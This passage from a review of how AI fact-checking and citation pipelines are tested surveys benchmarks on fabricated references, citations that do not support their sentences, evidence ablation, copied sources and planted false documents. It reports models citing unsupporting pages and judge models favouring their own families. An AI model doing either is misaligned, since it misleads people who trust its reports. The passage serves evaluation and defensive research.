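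CiteTracer gave the right diagnosis for 97.1% of 2,450 synthetic references, made mostly by altering details of real ones. It also flagged 97.1% of 957 real-world references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated, and marked the other 28 as uncertain. Because that set contained only fabrications, a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100%. On the synthetic set, which gives a better idea of false alarms, CiteTracer reported errors in 34 of 1,023 genuine references (3.3%) when it received them as structured data, and in 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when it had to read them from a PDF.

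Both programs would probably have accepted the second bixonimania preprint while it was online. Its title, authors and address matched a real page, and neither program checks whether the research a page describes took place.

### Checking that a source supports the statement

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests the citations in reports by 14 models. A program pairs each sentence with its citation and opens the link. A language model then judges whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for five of the models.

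| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a working page on the right subject, but the page supported the cited sentence less than half the time. More searching lowered this support rate. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

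The program may be too harsh on some reports. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it was not meant to support. The companies have also released newer models since. Even so, the gap between relevance and support is too wide to ignore, and a test that only checked whether the links open would miss it.

Support checking can also fail, because the cited source may itself be wrong. The Cureus paper did contain the sentence about bixonimania, so a citation to it would have passed.

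### Finding the agent that made the mistake

A support check on the final text doesn't show which agent went wrong. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, therefore compare each agent's output with its own input. For each sentence, their program asks:

1. Does the agent's input support the sentence? If not, the agent made something up.
2. Do the supporting parts of the input have citations?
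3. Did the agent pass those citations on?

If the sentence passes, the program repeats the test on the agent that supplied the input, working back until it finds an error or reaches the original document. This can detect laundering, where a statement loses its source or is credited to a more credible one before it reaches the judge.

Hirsch's team tested three open systems that write research reports. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in anywhere from 0.9% of sentences, with GPT-5 nano, to 14.9%, with gpt-oss-20b. In one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. Replacing AI-Q's research notes with original snippets raised the precision of its citations from 87.6% to 94.1%. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but that gain is less certain because the standard errors were about four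 points. These results support passing the original text to the judge along with any summary.

Lin and colleagues take a different approach in their January 2026 benchmark, FactArena, which ranks 16 models on each stage of fact-checking. The models worked on 400 claims from two datasets based on Wikipedia. For each stage, four judge models compared the work of two anonymous contestants and picked the better one. About 13,000 of these judgments gave each contestant a rating like a chess player's:

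chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall rating, 1,320. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most accurate verdicts, 66.5% compared with o3's 65.0%, but its rating was only 1,084. The rating formula implies that the judges would prefer o3's work to Gemini's about 80% of the time.

Lin and colleagues rightly conclude that accuracy alone gives an incomplete picture. But their second-placed model, DeepSeek-R1, gave the right verdict on only 55.1% of claims, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts. The judges may have rewarded work that looked thorough. All 16 models have newer successors, but a stage-wise rating will still measure preference unless it is checked against the truth. The audit by Pavlíček and colleagues avoids this problem by following the reference evidence from stage to stage.

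FactArena also rewrites claims that have become too easy. Every model was right on 85 of the 400 claims. When another model reversed the meaning of those 85, average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Some drop was to be expected, because the claims were selected for having been judged correctly by every model. The rest may mean that some models had recognised familiar statements without checking them.

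### Removing the decisive evidence

A more direct test of whether a verdict depends on its evidence is to change the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences behind it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. They repeated this for four rounds. Once the evidence is gone, a checker should abstain. Their main measure is:

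sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion ÷ accuracy before it)

The table shows results on claims from FEVER. The last column follows from the sensitivity scores, and a low figure is good.

| Checker | Official verdict given before deletion | Same after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 96% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain without evidence | 96% | 1% |

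The last two checkers have the same accuracy score, but only one depends on its evidence. These are small or older models, and the test needs to be repeated on current ones, which have learned more facts and so have more opportunity to answer from memory.

A verdict can survive the deletion without coming from memory, because another sentence may state the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 196 questions from a test set of long documents. In 24% of them, a passage outside the official evidence supported the same fact as a passage inside it. The same problem is likely on the web, where many newspapers may carry the same agency report, so the tester has to remove every copy.

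### Replacing independent sources with copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether judges count copies as confirmation. The researchers wrote 80 false statements about invented people, so no model could know the answers, and presented each statement as a news report. The next table shows the share of statements each judge accepted as true.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies with a note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
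|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A judge that accounted for copying would give the same answer in the first three columns. The two small models' answers varied widely across these columns, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any statement after reading it once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but with the note it accepted fewer statements than it had from a single report. It also rejected all the true statements about invented people, so it apparently treated the note as a warning rather than simply counting the three reports as one.

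A judge could pass this test by ignoring the number of sources altogether, so a second test has to check that real confirmation still counts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, do both. Their agents read a network of facts in which several routes can lead to the same study, for example through its table and its conclusion. The wording stays the same while the number of studies changes. Average confidence in the claim was:

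| Model | One study, one route | One study, five routes | Five studies, five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3 4B became more confident when it was given the same study five times, while four more studies barely increased its confidence. The other two models responded more sensibly, although Qwen3 8B reported five sources when there was only one.

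Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B to stop revisiting the same study. It made fewer repeat visits, but it stopped searching so early that it reached only about a third of the sources when six were available, compared with more than four-fifths for the untrained model. The training would have seemed successful if the test had measured only repetition.

### Adding a false document

The attack success rate, the share of verdicts that planted documents reverse, is already a test of false evidence. It needs two controls, one of which is a second run with no planted document, to count the verdicts that change by chance.

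The other control is to check the false documents themselves. For *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), people reviewed 100 passages that a model had altered to change the correct verdict, and only 88 matched the intended label. A perfect judge could therefore be marked wrong on about one passage in eight.

A tester could combine all these changes on one claim. The following versions of the Connery claim are an illustration, not a published test.

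| Change to the evidence pool | What a good checker should do |
|---|---|
| None, run the check again | Give the same verdict |
| Remove every page that identifies Scoopertino as satire | Move from refuted to not enough evidence |
| Replace three independent debunkings with three copies of one | Keep the verdict, with lower confidence |
| Add a false page saying that Apple's archive holds the letter | Keep the verdict and question the page |

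### Measuring shared errors

To find out whether agents make the same mistakes, a tester has to record each agent's verdict before any discussion, on claims with known answers. Suppose two agents check 100 claims and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about four. If they are both wrong on 12, the correlation is:

r = (share both get wrong − q²) ÷ (q × (1 − q)) = (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.5

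Here q, the error rate of each agent, is 0.2. The tester can then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If r falls to 0.2 when the agents search separately, shared evidence probably caused much of the excess. If r falls only when the agents run on different models, the shared model is the likelier cause.

The tester should also report how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, since an average correlation can hide a few claims that defeat every agent.

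*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that treating many reports from one source as independent can produce false confidence. Language-model agents read synthetic documents and estimated a hidden quantity, and a program combined their reports this way. The program's stated range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same source, because the range kept narrowing without any new evidence.

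The errors in repeated readings had a correlation of about 0.72. By the formula for the effective number of agents, 32 such readings are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

### Recording where every statement came from

Bara also proves that no program can always tell copies from independent reports by reading them, since two identical sentences may come from one observation or from two. In one experiment, a program grouped reports by similarity. Rewording the reports changed its count of groups by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of true sources changed it by only 0.04.

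The pipeline therefore has to record origins as it works. A useful record for each statement would contain:

- the exact passage, with its address and date
- the source that the passage names
- the earliest document or witness the pipeline could reach, or "unknown"
- every agent that has rewritten the statement since

For JoBlo's story about Connery, the second and third entries would both be Scoopertino, so a judge could see that the film site added no confirmation. The record has to cover individual statements rather than whole pages. As Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, two articles can share a source for one claim and have separate sources for another.

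Liu, Zhou and Wang gave four small open models the same 160 words as either one record or four. Splitting one source into four records increased its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 points, and merging four sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. A tester can check whether a pipeline makes either mistake by giving it documents whose origins are known.

Even when no record exists, a detector can find some copies. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Their text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but it linked none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded.

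They then tried comparing names, dates, figures and quotations, expecting that an independent reporter would usually add some new ones. The program classifies a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of reports that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists tend to add new details.

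Even imperfect detection of copied reports helps if the program removes the copies before the judge sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

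Simply counting the groups would not work, because a copy that the detector misses looks like a second source. If the detector catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. None of this helps against outlets that privately agree to publish the same lie in their own words.

### People and models as graders

Many of these tests eventually depend on human judgement, and experts are expensive and don't always agree. The annotators who checked Hirsch's program took about ten minutes a sentence and earned $35 an hour. At that rate, having two people review 1,000 sentences would cost nearly $12,000.

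The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa before a third person settled their disagreements. For FactArena, five experts compared 100 pairs of outputs, and their agreement with each other was 0.63. When the same expert judged a pair twice, agreement was still only 0.73. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but some reflects real differences over what counts as support. A test should keep the individual judgements, because a majority label doesn't show which claims a checker could reasonably disagree on.

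Experts also need to see more than the pipeline's own evidence. If they see only five copies of one article, they may mistake the copies for independent confirmation, just as the agents can. At least some of the experts should search for evidence themselves before they know the pipeline's verdict.

Language models are cheaper graders, but they can share the errors of the models they grade. Lin and colleagues found that, without written guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 favoured models from their own families. With guidelines, the four judges in FactArena agreed with the panel's majority between 87% and 96% of the time, yet the panel agreed with human experts on only 75% of pairs. Agreement among graders, like agreement among fact-checking agents, therefore doesn't prove accuracy. The GPT-5 mini grader used by Hirsch and colleagues matched the human label on 76% of 50 sentences.

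Grading errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If a grader catches 80% of unsupported statements and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, it will flag 24% of all statements when 20% are unsupported, which is close. When only 5% are unsupported, it will flag 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. People should therefore check a random sample of the grader's decisions, including some statements it passed, to estimate both kinds of error and correct the measured rate.

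### Which tests catch which failures

| Failure | Tests that can catch it | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Existence check, as in CiteAudit and CiteTracer | A real document with made-up content |
| Real source that doesn't support the statement | Support check on the cited page | A page that repeats a falsehood |
| Caveat or citation lost between agents | Comparison of each agent's output with its input | An error in the original document |
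| Circular sourcing | Swapping independent sources for copies, and origin records | Rewrites with new details, and outlets that coordinate privately |
| Citation laundering | Origin records that lead to a first-hand source, and expert review | A trail that ends offline |
| Agreement on fabricated evidence | Planted documents, with each agent's first verdict on record | Fakes unlike the ones planted |
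| Correlated errors | Correlation between agents' errors, and the error rate of unanimous verdicts | Rare claims missing from the test set |
| Verdict from memory | Removal of the cited evidence and all its copies | Memory that the model uses only alongside evidence |
| Verdict that changes by chance | Repeating an identical check | An error that recurs every time |
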